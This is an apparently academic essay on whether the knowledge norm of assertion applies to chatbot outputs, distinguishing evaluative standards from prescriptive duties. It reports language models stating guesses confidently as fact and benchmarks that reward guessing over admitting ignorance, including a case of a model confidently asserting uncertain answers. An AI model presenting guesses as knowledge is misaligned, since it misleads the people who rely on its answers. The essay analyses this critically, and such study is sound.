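# Evaluative and Prescriptive Norms of Assertion for the Outputs of Non-Agents

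## What is the knowledge norm of assertion, and why is it a puzzle for machines?

The knowledge norm of assertion is the principle that one should assert something only if one knows it. Philosophers of language and epistemologists who debate it have mostly had human speakers in mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce statements too, some of them false, and it is not obvious how a principle about what speakers must do could apply to these programs.

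An assertion is a speech act, something a person does by speaking or writing, in which the person presents something as true, as people do when they state or claim things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* contrasts it with other acts that have much the same subject matter: "There is beer in the fridge" would normally be an assertion, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" a question and "Put a beer in the fridge!" an order. The words alone do not determine which act someone performs. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a person who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without asserting that it is raining. False claims and lies are still assertions, since otherwise no assertion could break a rule against falsehood or lying.

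### The rule and its rivals

The standard wording of the knowledge norm comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defended it in 1996 and more fully in a 2000 book: "One must: assert p only if one knows p," where p is any claim. "Must" covers everything after the colon, so the rule prohibits asserting without knowledge but never obliges anyone to speak. Williamson thinks of knowledge as a kind of authority. On this view, as Benton explains in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, asserting without knowing is like giving someone a command without the authority to do so. Other rules also apply to assertions, including those of manners, confidentiality and morality, and they can outweigh this one. For example, someone who lies to save a life breaks the knowledge norm but may still be doing the right thing.

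The knowledge norm rules out every false assertion, however careful the speaker, because nobody can know a falsehood. It also rules out some true assertions. Suppose a woman sees that a café clock reads 4:35 and believes it. It is 4:35, but the clock stopped several days ago. She has a decent reason for her belief, but it is true only by accident, and philosophers generally deny that she knows the time. If she tells a friend that it is 4:35, she breaks the norm.

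Many philosophers find that too strict, and most of the rival norms ask for less.

- The truth norm, which Matthew Weiner defends, is that one should assert only what is true, so a lucky guess passes.
- The belief norm, which Kent Bach has stated, is that one should assert only what one believes, so an honest mistake passes, and so does a hunch if the speaker believes it.
- The justified belief norm, Jonathan Kvanvig's view, adds that the speaker needs good grounds for the belief, though the belief may turn out false.
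- The certainty norm, from Jason Stanley, goes the other way and asks for more than knowledge: the speaker's evidence must give the highest degree of justification.

Jennifer Lackey has a variant of the third that doesn't require belief. For her, the claim only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe, so a creationist teacher who respects the evidence may tell her class that humans evolved.

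### Why think that assertion requires knowledge?

The simplest argument for the knowledge norm is that it explains how people challenge assertions. If someone remarks that the museum shuts at five, a listener can almost always fairly ask, "How do you know?", even though the speaker made no claim about her own knowledge. "I never said I knew" would be a very odd reply. Turri, in *Evidence and Argument*, ranks such challenges by how aggressive they are. A listener who says "How do you know?" asks the speaker to show her authority, one who says "Do you really know that?" openly questions it, and one who says "You don't know that!" rejects it. We would expect this pattern if speakers need knowledge in order to assert. The norm also explains why people usually decline a question by saying "Sorry, I don't know". Everyone accepts this as a relevant reply to a question about the conversion rate from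 litres to quarts, even though the question was about units and not the person's state of mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates this argument the least compelling of the standard ones, for two reasons. A speaker can usually meet the challenge by giving good reasons, without proving that she knows. And "Are you sure?" is just as natural a challenge, which by the same logic would support the certainty norm. Defenders answer the second point, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* reports, by noting that "Do you know whether the museum is open?" works as an opening request for information, interchangeable with "Is the museum open?", whereas "Are you certain that the museum is open?" does not. Speakers therefore use talk of knowledge both to prompt assertions and to challenge them, but talk of certainty only to challenge them. This reply helps against the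 certainty norm, but much less against the view that good reasons suffice for assertion.

A second argument is that people are criticised for asserting what they do not know. According to Maitra and Weatherson's *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, it is close to orthodoxy that a speaker should not assert something they merely guessed, even if the guess is right. Lotteries give a sharper example. Suppose the draw has taken place, neither of two friends has heard the result, and one flatly tells the other, "Your ticket did not win." To many people this sounds wrong however high the odds that it is true, and Williamson's explanation is that the speaker does not know it. Not everyone shares this reaction, and Benton, who finds the overall case for the knowledge norm overwhelming, concedes that the lottery example is one of its weaker parts.

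Experiments have not settled whether assertion requires knowledge. Turri described a market manager, Mallory, whose employee asks whether avocados have vitamin K. Some participants read that she knows they do, others that she does not know this, and all judged whether she should tell the employee that they do. Across scenarios of this kind, adding knowledge multiplied the odds of a "yes" by nearly 350, and the effect remained very large in follow-up studies where Mallory had the belief, or the evidence, in both versions. But in later studies by Markus Kneer, and by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel, most participants accepted well-grounded assertions that happened to be false. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced part of the conflict to the word "should", which can mean what would serve a person's aims or what a rule demands. When they restricted the word to the second meaning, answers overwhelmingly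 favoured norms that permit a justified falsehood. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, likewise argues that the norm people enforce on one another does not require truth, let alone knowledge.

The exact content of the norm is therefore still open. Philosophers agree much more widely that stating a mere guess as fact is faulty. Even those who would excuse a well-grounded false assertion face pressure to explain why it seems worse than a well-grounded true one.

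### How a language model comes to state things

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. That writing is full of declarative sentences, so the model's output is too. A pretrained model continues text plausibly but may not answer questions helpfully, so a second stage follows. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists the main parts of this stage as training on instructions, training on people's preferences between rival answers, and, for tasks with checkable results, training on rewards that a program can assign automatically. The finished chatbot still builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities, so two runs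 on the same question can give different answers.

They can also give different wrong answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

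Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model can learn spelling and grammar from their patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to get each one from its training text. The number of facts that appear exactly once in that text helps estimate how many similar facts never appear. Kalai and colleagues use this to show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which the text repeats many times.

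Later training should correct this, but does so only partly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

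Newer models still have this problem. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* nevertheless argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### The bridge

Suppose that a small road bridge opened in 1934 and that only one old newspaper notice records the date. Someone asks a chatbot when the bridge opened. On one run, it answers 1931 with full confidence. On another, it answers 1934 with equal confidence, but only by luck, because nothing in the model favoured the correct year over nearby ones. On a third, it says that it does not know.

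We can start by supposing that a human guide gave these answers. The 1931 answer breaks both the truth norm and the knowledge norm. The lucky 1934 satisfies the truth norm but breaks the knowledge norm, and it shows why the difference might matter. A visitor who hears it gets the right year, but from a source that would have given a wrong one in the same tone. A guide who admits ignorance asserts nothing about the date and so does not break the knowledge norm on that question. Admitting ignorance is easy to overrate, though, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would be useless even though, as Kalai and colleagues observed in their 2025 paper, it would make no errors.

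Which of the chatbot's answers count as hallucinations similarly depends on the definition. If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, only the 1931 answer is one. Some researchers instead use the word for any output without a basis in the training text or the user's prompt, which makes the lucky 1934 answer a hallucination too. Defining it as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact covers both answers, and so fits better with the knowledge norm, which both answers violate.

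### The puzzle

Williamson's rule is hard to apply when there is no guide, only a machine, because it begins with "One must". A thermometer that shows 15 degrees in a 22-degree room has given a bad reading, and its owner may throw it away for that reason. But nobody thinks the thermometer neglected a duty, since it can't be required to do anything.

A chatbot is a harder case because people tell it what to do in words and it often complies, though it may not recognise a requirement in doing so. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence may be true even though nobody can sensibly assert it, and defenders of the knowledge norm make the same point with "know" in place of "believe". The models largely recognised the absurdity,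 but they were much more tolerant of the sentence when the speaker was only reading its first half off a worksheet. This suggests some grasp of the difference between asserting and reciting.

The models did less well on a further test. The researchers described a speaker whose evidence shows that something is so but who believes that it is not. When asked what they could say in that position, the models would only deny the claim, but when asked who might utter the paradoxical sentence, they included that speaker. They did not interpret other speakers by the rule that their own choices followed. Their written reasoning often named Moore and applied a remembered rule about his paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Eleven of the twelve models were open-weight and the other was the small Claude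 Haiku 5.5, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. It is also unclear how many people could pass the second test. Even so, a model's ability to discuss a rule fluently is weak evidence that the model is bound by it.

So the knowledge norm seems meant for someone who can understand a requirement and act on it, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can. Yet the 1931 answer is plainly bad, and it seems to have the same fault as a person's assertion that breaks the norm. Either the norm applies to the chatbot, and there should be someone who broke it, or it doesn't, and something else has to explain what is wrong with the answer.

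One response is that a norm can grade a thing as good or bad without telling anyone to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* lists philosophers who read the knowledge norm roughly this way, as a standard for successful assertion. Another response is that chatbots don't assert at all, perhaps because assertion requires an intention that they lack. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests calling their output "quasi-assertion" in that case, but notes that the label alone does not show that people learn from it differently. The label also doesn't help someone who has had 1931 engraved on a plaque for the bridge. That person has a real complaint about the answer, whatever it is called, and may reasonably want to know whether to direct it at the chatbot, the company that built it, the company that put it on a website, or only the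 person who trusted it.

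## How does grading a thing differ from telling someone what to do?

Whoever had 1931 engraved on the plaque can complain that the chatbot's answer was bad without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, just as people complain about knives, batteries and umbrellas. Such complaints rely on an evaluative norm, or standard, which fixes what makes a thing of some kind good or defective but doesn't require anybody to do anything. A prescriptive norm, or duty, which some authors call "regulative", requires, forbids or permits an agent to do something. Moral philosophers worked out most of this distinction long before chatbots existed.

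### Good of its kind

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that nothing is simply good or bad, only a good or bad thing of some kind. He contrasted "good" with "red". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and another, who is colour-blind but has sharper eyes, sees that it is a car, together they can establish that it is a red car. They can't establish in the same way that it is a good car, because there is nothing to find out about its goodness until they know what kind of thing it is. "Small" works like "good", since a small elephant is not a small animal.

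No one description fits all good things, but the kind of thing settles which description applies, so goodness isn't a matter of taste. Geach pointed out that there is no one number by which we can always multiply a number to get its square, yet every number has a definite square. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't yet understand "good hygrometer". They need to learn that hygrometers measure humidity, and what makes one good depends on that purpose rather than on what anybody likes.

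So before grading the chatbot's sentence about 1931, we need to decide what we are grading it as. It is a rather good continuation of the text, because it is grammatical, relevant and plausible, but a bad answer to someone who wants to know when the bridge opened. These two verdicts don't conflict.

We grade tools by their purpose. In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright says that a good knife is one that serves well the purpose essentially connected with knives. He distinguishes being good in this sense from being useful. A blunt knife is useful to someone who has nothing else to cut a rope with, but it is still a poor knife. Similarly, the 1931 answer might win a point in a pub quiz whose organiser had made the same mistake, but it would still be a poor answer.

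Bodily organs show that a standard doesn't need a user with a purpose. Von Wright thought we call a heart bad because of the pain it causes its owner or the things it stops the owner from doing. A deformed heart that pumps normally isn't a bad one. A weak heart falls short of a standard, but it hasn't neglected a duty to pump. In von Wright's companion book on norms, *Norm and Action*, a prescription is something that an authority issues to one or more agents, whereas we can grade a heart or a knife without anyone issuing anything to it.

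In *Normativity* (2008), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson divided normative judgements into evaluative and directive ones. She held that a thing's kind sometimes determines what a good one must be like. This is true of toasters but not of pebbles, since being a pebble doesn't determine what would make one pebble better than another. The philosopher Richard Holton summed up her account of how things ought to behave for MIT News by saying that a toaster that didn't toast would be defective. Thomson, following Geach, denied that good toasters share some further property with good people and good tennis players, and her account doesn't imply that they do.

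She counted "a toaster should toast evenly" as a directive judgement, along with "Edward ought to get a haircut" and "Frances must move her rook". Unlike Edward and Frances, a toaster can't take direction from anyone. So her directives include more than duties, and the words "should" and "ought" are not enough to show that somebody has a duty.

### The clock and the clockmaker

Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, had already examined this use of "ought" in 1969. For example, he said that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. He called such a rule an "ought-to-be" and contrasted it with an "ought-to-do", a rule about how someone should act. In *Deberes de ser*, Giromini (2023) sets out the general form of an ought-to-be: X ought to be in a certain state whenever such and such is the case. X can be an object or a person, and it need not understand the rule. The clock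 can strike correctly without any idea of what striking or a quarter of an hour is.

Sellars also claimed that every ought-to-be implies an ought-to-do. If the clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, then the clockmaker who repairs it ought to make it do so. As Giromini explains, this separates the thing that has to fit the rule from the person who has to see that it does. We call the clock's behaviour correct or incorrect, but we praise or reproach the clockmaker. Sellars called ought-to-bes "rules of criticism" and ought-to-dos "rules of action", terms that O'Shea (2018) also uses in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*.

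Sellars was mainly interested in how children learn to speak. A small child ought to say "red" when looking at something red, but at first only the parents grasp that rule. They encourage some responses and discourage others until the right pattern appears. As Sellars (1974) puts it in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's." He compared this process to natural selection, which produced the so-called language of bees without any trainer. Training a language model on rewards looks much like the parents' method. But Sellars's child eventually learns to think about words as well as things. She can then criticise other speakers and herself, and follow rules of action about her own speech. Successful training doesn't by itself show that a model can do the same.

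Not every ought-to-be seems to give somebody a duty. A clock in an abandoned house that strikes at the wrong times is defective, but if its owner is dead, nobody has to mend it. Giromini also thinks that Sellars's formulation of the implication needs revising. It seems safer to say that an ought-to-be gives a duty to whoever is responsible for the thing, if anyone is. On this view, the falsehood of the 1931 answer doesn't settle who, if anyone, failed in a duty. Showing what a developer owes the people who read its chatbot's answers requires a separate argument.

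### Three ways to tell them apart

The word "ought" is a poor guide, so it helps to have some tests. The tests are easiest to understand through three cases. The first is the café clock that stopped several days ago at 4:35. The second is a careless witness to a road accident who tells the police that a van was speeding, although he was behind a parked lorry and saw the van only after it had stopped. The third is the chatbot that gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened.

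**Does the norm have an addressee?** A duty is always somebody's duty. The norm that clocks should show the right time applies to the café clock but isn't addressed to it. If the norm gives anyone something to do, it's the café owner. The duty not to tell the police things one doesn't know is addressed to the witness, who can understand it and act on it. A developer can type "state only what you know" into the chatbot's instructions, and that sentence is directed at the chatbot, as a spoken command may be directed at a voice-operated lamp. It is disputed whether the chatbot can receive the sentence as a requirement, but we can call the 1931 answer bad without settling that.

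A duty usually lapses when someone is unable to fulfill it, but a standard still applies to a thing that can't meet it. Philosophers call the principle about duties "ought implies can", meaning that someone ought to do a thing only if they can do it. The stopped clock can't keep time, and that inability is exactly what is wrong with it. The witness could easily have said that he didn't see the van moving, so his duty stands. If a concussion had left him unable to tell memory from guesswork, his duty would plausibly lapse, but his statement to the police would still be a bad one.

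Suppose, similarly, that nothing in the chatbot separates the dates it has learned from the dates it is guessing. It would then no longer have a duty to withhold the guesses, but 1931 would be just as bad an answer as before. On one run the chatbot did say that it didn't know, but this shows only that it can produce those words. To have the duty, it would need to be able to produce them because it doesn't know. The same test explains why "all language models hallucinate" might be part of a developer's defence but could never make 1931 a good answer.

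"Ought implies can" is disputed, because a man who has gambled away the rent money arguably still ought to pay the rent. A norm that still applies when it can't be met might therefore be a duty rather than a standard, so this test works better alongside the others than alone.

**Does a breach without an excuse warrant blame?** To blame someone, in the sense used here, is to hold them at fault for breaching a duty without an excuse. The witness has no excuse, so the police can fairly blame him. We may also blame the café owner for leaving a stopped clock on the wall for days, but a customer who shouts at the clock is only venting frustration. People shout at chatbots too, but whether they are ever right to do so depends on whether a chatbot can have duties, so we can't use this test to determine independently which sort of norm the chatbot broke. The test does show that a bad answer like 1931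 isn't enough to justify blaming the chatbot, just as a wrong reading isn't enough to justify blaming the clock.

Even for people, blame is separate from both kinds of norm. Someone who breaks a duty may not be to blame if they have a good excuse. Some prescriptions hardly seem to involve blame at all. If Edward ought to get a haircut and doesn't, he has ignored good advice, but few would hold it against him. And a liar who has the facts wrong may accidentally say something true. His statement then meets the truth norm, but he is still to blame for trying to deceive. So someone who hears a false statement can reasonably ask whether it was defective, whether anybody broke a duty in making it, and whether that person deserves blame, and the answers may differ.

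### What epistemologists say about belief

Epistemologists had to draw the same distinction for belief, largely because people have so little control over what they believe. It seems plain that you ought to believe you are reading now. Yet as Chrisman (2008) points out in *Ought to Believe*, no reward would enable you simply to decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony. If every "ought" required the kind of control we have over raising a hand, it would never be true that anyone ought to believe anything. Chrisman avoids this conclusion by treating the oughts of belief as rules of criticism in Sellars's sense. These rules apply to a person's beliefs whether or not the person can choose them, and they are connected with rules of action that involve the believer's community.

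Conor McHugh used a similar idea to explain the link between belief and truth. Greenberg and Cowie (2017), in *Is the Norm on Belief Evaluative?*, who reject his argument, compare two ways of stating the norm:

- The prescriptive version is that a person ought to believe a claim if it is true and ought not to believe it if it is false.
- The evaluative version is that a person's belief is good if it is true and bad if it is false.

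The prescriptive version runs into problems because it requires everyone to believe whatever is true. A sentence joining together every truth would itself be true, but no human mind could take it in. "It is raining but nobody believes that it is raining" may well be true, but it becomes false as soon as anyone believes it. The evaluative version avoids both problems because it only grades the beliefs people form and doesn't require them to form any.

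Greenberg and Cowie reply that a more careful duty also avoids impossible demands. It could cover only claims on which the person already has some attitude, and require a belief only if it would be true once held. McHugh objects that such repairs make the rule too complicated to guide anyone's thinking, but Greenberg and Cowie do not accept this as a reason to prefer his version. They seem right that only certain duties make impossible demands. Williamson's rule for assertion never does, since anyone can comply with it by keeping quiet.

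McHugh thinks it implausible that people ought to do or bring about whatever would be good. That principle would leave each of us with an endless list of good things to bring about. But without some principle of this general kind, no duty follows from a standard. Greenberg and Cowie note that anyone who starts from an evaluative norm still has to show how believers' duties follow from it, and that McHugh does not claim to have done so.

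The distinction also helps with a dilemma described in *Norms of Belief* (Simion, Kelp and Ghijsen 2016). Suppose a perfect illusion gives someone good grounds for false beliefs. Her beliefs violate a strict norm, such as one that requires knowledge, even though she seems justified in holding them. They satisfy a milder norm that requires only good grounds, but that norm cannot explain what is wrong with their being false. *Norms of Belief* proposes a framework in which her beliefs are justified but are not good beliefs. This is much easier to accept if grading a belief and settling whether she was right to hold it don't have to depend on the same norm.

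### Are standards only duties in disguise?

Some philosophers doubt that there are two kinds of norm. Geach's opponents at Oxford, most famously R. M. Hare, held that "That is a good book" means something like "I recommend that book" or "Choose that book". A more cautious version is that calling a toaster good means saying there is reason to choose it. Evaluations would then be prescriptions. The engineering version of this doubt is that norms apply only to human agents, not to artefacts. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, calls this the standard approach and argues instead that technology involves at least two kinds of normativity, one concerning what engineers ought to do and one concerning normative statements about artefacts.

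Geach held that "good" mainly describes. If we call a man a good burglar, we aren't recommending him. In rare cases the description might guide someone's choice, such as a commando leader who needs a burglar for a special job, but the rest of us understand it without wanting a burglar. Likewise, someone who understood cricket but had no interest in it could say what makes a good pitch for batting. Giromini makes a related point about Sellars's clock. Saying that it is working properly doesn't imply that the clockmaker's intention to make it strike was reasonable.

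A defender of the reduction can reply that "good burglar" gives a conditional reason, one for anyone who wants a burglar. This may be right. Calling something good is closely connected to choosing it, and Geach himself thought it would be nonsense to describe a people who regularly chose the knives they thought bad. But even if the whole reduction is right, and "This is a good toaster" means that a person who wants toast has reason to choose it, that reason applies to the shopper and not to the toaster. If a shopper ignores it and buys a worse toaster, any mistake is the shopper's.

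The same holds for the chatbot's answer. If "1931 is a bad answer" is really a prescription, the obvious reading is that people who want the right date have reason not to rely on this answer. That prescription is for the person ordering the plaque, and perhaps for a company deciding whether to put the chatbot on its website. The reduction would turn a standard for answers into advice for the people who use them, without creating a duty for the chatbot.

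The difference between grading an assertion and telling someone what to do is hard to notice with human speakers, because they usually also choose what to say. Geach observed that we can go through life without choosing a toaster or a burglar, but nobody can avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting bad bears on what the agent is to do. A witness who realises that a guess makes bad testimony has a reason not to offer one. But Geach also warned that a good move in chess need not be a good human action. Assertions are similar, since a lie that saves a life is a bad assertion but may be a good action. A chatbot's answer has its faults whether or not anything in the chatbot chose it. Those faults could count as reasons for the chatbot only if it chooses what to say in something like the way a witness does.

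## Is the knowledge norm a standard for assertions or a duty of speakers?

The word "must", like "ought", can state a standard as well as a duty, so Williamson's use of it doesn't show that his rule imposes a duty. A good key must fit its lock, for example, but keys have no duties. To find out which kind of norm Williamson proposed, we have to look at how he connects it with assertion.

### A rule like the rules of a game

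In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) compares the knowledge norm to the rules of a game. He doesn't think it's obvious that assertion has such rules, but supposes that it does to see what this would explain. In his sense, a rule is "constitutive" of an act only if it necessarily governs every performance of that act. People who let bishops move in any direction would be playing a game other than chess. Similarly, people whose statements were not subject to the knowledge norm would be doing something other than asserting.

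A speaker who breaks the knowledge norm by asserting what she doesn't know is still asserting. Kelp and Simion, in *The C account of assertion*, compare her to a draughts player who cheats but is still playing. But Williamson thinks that a player needs some sensitivity to the difference between keeping the rules and breaking them. Someone with none wouldn't be playing draughts, even if he happened to move every piece diagonally. Similarly, if a chatbot had no sensitivity to the difference between stating what it knows and stating what it doesn't, then on Williamson's view it couldn't break the knowledge norm, because it wouldn't be asserting anything.

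None of this settles whether the norm is a standard or a duty. Many philosophers take the term "constitutive rule" from John Searle, for whom such rules work like definitions. In chess, for example, attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate. Nobody can disobey that rule, since an attack that leaves the king a way out isn't checkmate. Searle contrasted constitutive rules with "regulative" rules, such as "Do not chew with your mouth open", which tell people what to do and which people can break. Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, points out that Williamson's rule looks regulative by this test. For Marsili, calling it constitutive adds only that it applies to assertion directly, unlike the rule against talking with one's mouth full, which applies to assertion only because it is a rule about eating politely. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted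 Kinds*, defends Williamson's conception and argues that it describes games better than Searle's does.

Even if it does, game rules can serve as standards as well as duties. If a faulty chess program moves a bishop straight up the board, the move is illegal, but we needn't think the program neglected a duty. A person who made the same move on purpose would also be cheating. Similarly, Williamson's rule might only divide assertions into proper and improper ones, or it might also bind the people who make them. He writes that his "must" expresses the kind of obligation "characteristic of constitutive rules", but this description doesn't specify what that kind is. Ball, in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, finds the matter unclear and leaves it unresolved.

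Kelp and Simion accept the knowledge norm but deny that it is the one rule that makes assertion what it is. They imagine a compulsive liar who knows a great deal and says only what he believes to be false. Nearly everything he says breaks the norm, yet he is plainly making assertions. By contrast, someone who nearly always moved draughts pieces vertically and horizontally wouldn't be playing draughts. A defender could reply that the norm constitutes the practice of asserting, not each act. Kelp and Simion answer with a whole population of such liars, whose listeners know about the lying and infer the opposite of whatever they hear. They think these people would still be making assertions, although one might wonder whether their sentences had just changed meaning. If Kelp and Simion are right, the norm needs a basis other than the comparison with games.

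### Two senses of "must"

Some philosophers try to derive the norm from more familiar rules. Frank Hindriks argued as follows:

1. Asserting something involves expressing a belief in it.
2. In situations of normal trust, one must express a belief only if one has it.
3. One must believe something only if one knows it.
4. So, in situations of normal trust, one must assert something only if one knows it.

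Ball objects that "must" changes meaning between the two rules. The rule about expressing beliefs is a moral rule of sincerity. The rule about having them is epistemic and concerns how well a person manages her own beliefs. Suppose a guide has a hunch that the bridge opened in 1931, believes it and says so. He is sincere, so he keeps the moral rule. He breaks the epistemic rule, but he would break it just as much if he believed his hunch and kept quiet, so neither rule forbids him to speak.

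Hindriks and Barteld Kooi reply that using a word in two senses is not a fallacy unless the argument improperly relies on the difference. Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, answers that they still have to show how the senses are connected. Combining a legal "must" with a moral one, for example, requires some assumption about how law and morality are related.

Ball suggests a way to repair the argument. The repaired version assumes that speakers who assert something express an intention that their listeners believe it, that it is morally wrong to undermine other people's epistemic obligations, and that listeners can know what they hear only when the speaker knows it. A speaker who asserts without knowing would then be leading listeners to believe something they don't know. This argument gives speakers a duty, but some philosophers dispute its assumption about how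 listeners gain knowledge. It also covers only situations of normal trust, whereas Williamson's rule covers every assertion. In *Speech Acts*, Ball offers another derivation, which starts from the natural character of assertion.

Another of Ball's doubts bears more directly on the difference between standards and duties. The rule for belief might be a personal obligation, requiring each of us to make sure that our beliefs are knowledge. Or it might be impersonal, so that beliefs ought to be knowledge just as clocks ought to show the right time. If it is impersonal, Hindriks's argument starts from a standard for beliefs and ends with a duty of speakers, so it needs a further step to get from one to the other.

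### Kelp and Simion's two norms

In *Sharing Knowledge*, Kelp and Simion (2021) try to fill a gap of this kind. They argue that assertion has an evaluative norm and a prescriptive one, and that the prescriptive norm follows from the evaluative one.

They begin with what assertion is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, which is part of why animals still have hearts. Philosophers call this an etiological function: an effect that was beneficial in the past and so helps explain why the kind of thing still exists. Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, a critical notice of the book, quotes the exact conditions. Things of a certain type have the function of producing some effect in a system, such as an animal or a community, if and only if:

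- past things of that type produced the effect in the system's ancestors;
- producing the effect benefited those ancestors;
- this benefit helps explain why the type exists in the system now.

Kelp and Simion think that assertion meets these conditions, with knowledge in hearers as the effect. People benefited from learning from one another where to find water, and this is part of why people still tell one another things. Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, describes the feedback that keeps such a practice going. If listeners never learned anything true from what they heard, they would stop believing it, and speakers whom nobody believed would stop telling people things.

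According to Kelp and Simion, a thing with a function is good of its kind if and only if it is disposed to fulfil that function by functioning normally in normal conditions. A healthy heart on a surgeon's tray is still a good heart, even though it isn't pumping blood. Their evaluative norm for assertion is therefore that an assertion is epistemically good if and only if it is disposed to give hearers knowledge of the asserted claim by functioning normally in normal conditions. So a well-informed guide's answer can be good even if a passing lorry drowns it out.

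Their prescriptive norm is the knowledge norm itself. It concerns the speaker's knowledge, while the evaluative norm concerns the hearer's, so an assertion can satisfy one and break the other. Lackey's creationist teacher tells her class that humans evolved. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, and her assertion breaks the prescriptive norm. But her pupils can plausibly come to know it from her, which would make the assertion good by the evaluative norm.

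Kelp and Simion add three conditions to get from the function to the rule. It must matter that things of the type fulfil their function reliably. There must be several ways of producing them, some more reliable than others. And the producers must be human agents who are averse to criticism. Where all three hold, it "makes sense" to regulate the activity by rules that help ensure that the function is fulfilled reliably.

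It seems to make sense to have a rule for assertion, because people act on what others tell them and need it to be reliable. A guide, for example, can look up a date, trust a vague memory or make the date up, and guides don't like being corrected by visitors. Kelp and Simion argue that the knowledge norm is a suitable rule because, in the vast majority of cases, hearers gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it. Simion's *Knowledge-First Epistemology* has since extended this approach to belief, evidence and action, treating knowledge as the central function in each.

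### Speakers who do not mind criticism

The condition about criticism is easy to overlook because nearly all speakers used to meet it. A rule makes people more reliable by giving them grounds to criticise one another, and criticism works because people want to avoid it. For example, a guide who gets a date wrong in front of a group will probably check the next one or say that she isn't sure.

Graham's account of social norms describes this mechanism in more detail. In many parts of the United States, people hold a shop door for the stranger behind them and disapprove of those who don't. South Koreans have no such norm and take no offence when the door closes. People follow the norms they have partly because they would feel guilt or shame if they broke them, and partly because they fear losing other people's esteem. Speakers also have reputations to protect, since others may stop believing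 them if they lie.

Suppose that the chatbot that answered 1931, like a thermometer, feels no shame and doesn't care about anyone's esteem. A visitor who types "You don't know that!" may get an apology and perhaps a better answer, but unless the developer uses the complaint to change the model, the next visitor may well get 1931 again. It still matters whether the chatbot's answers are right, and it may still be able to look dates up instead of guessing. But criticising it is no longer a way to get more reliable statements from it, so Kelp and Simion's reason for subjecting it to the rule no longer applies.

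Training the chatbot with rewards and penalties might do for it what criticism does for the guide. But the chatbot then improves because its developer decided to improve it, and the people at the company are probably the ones who mind criticism, if anyone does.

Some people don't mind criticism either, and nobody thinks that a shameless gossip may say whatever he likes. Kelp and Simion could answer that their condition concerns assertion as a type, and that most assertions come from people who do mind. That answer gets weaker as machines produce more of the statements that people read. I also don't find it very convincing to say that a chatbot falls under the rule simply by joining in, because the gossip can at least understand the rule and could keep it if he chose to.

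The evaluative norm, on the other hand, isn't defined in terms of human agents or criticism. If chatbot answers have the function of giving people knowledge, 1931 is a bad answer whatever the chatbot is like. The missing condition doesn't prove that a chatbot has no duties, since Kelp and Simion describe only one situation in which a rule makes sense. In later work on AI, they connect obligations with functions more directly.

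### One function or many?

Kelp and Simion mostly write as though assertion had a single function that matters. Ichikawa argues that their own conditions give it many, and that this leads to contradictions. Suppose sweaters have two functions, keeping people warm and making them look good. A warm but unflattering sweater is then both a good sweater, because it is disposed to keep its wearer warm, and not a good sweater, because it isn't disposed to make its wearer look good.

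Assertions, like sweaters, plausibly have more than one function. Besides generating knowledge, past assertions gave people true beliefs, settled questions, built social ties and got groups to act together, and all of these benefits may help explain why people still assert things. Kelp and Simion say in a footnote that they simply assume generating knowledge in hearers is assertion's only epistemic function.

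Graham thinks that the function of assertion is to produce true belief. If so, the chatbot's lucky answer of 1934 seems good, because someone who believes it has a true belief about when the bridge opened. If the function is to produce knowledge, the answer seems bad, because that person still doesn't know when the bridge opened. Ichikawa sees no reason why assertion shouldn't have both functions, in which case Graham needn't disagree with Kelp and Simion.

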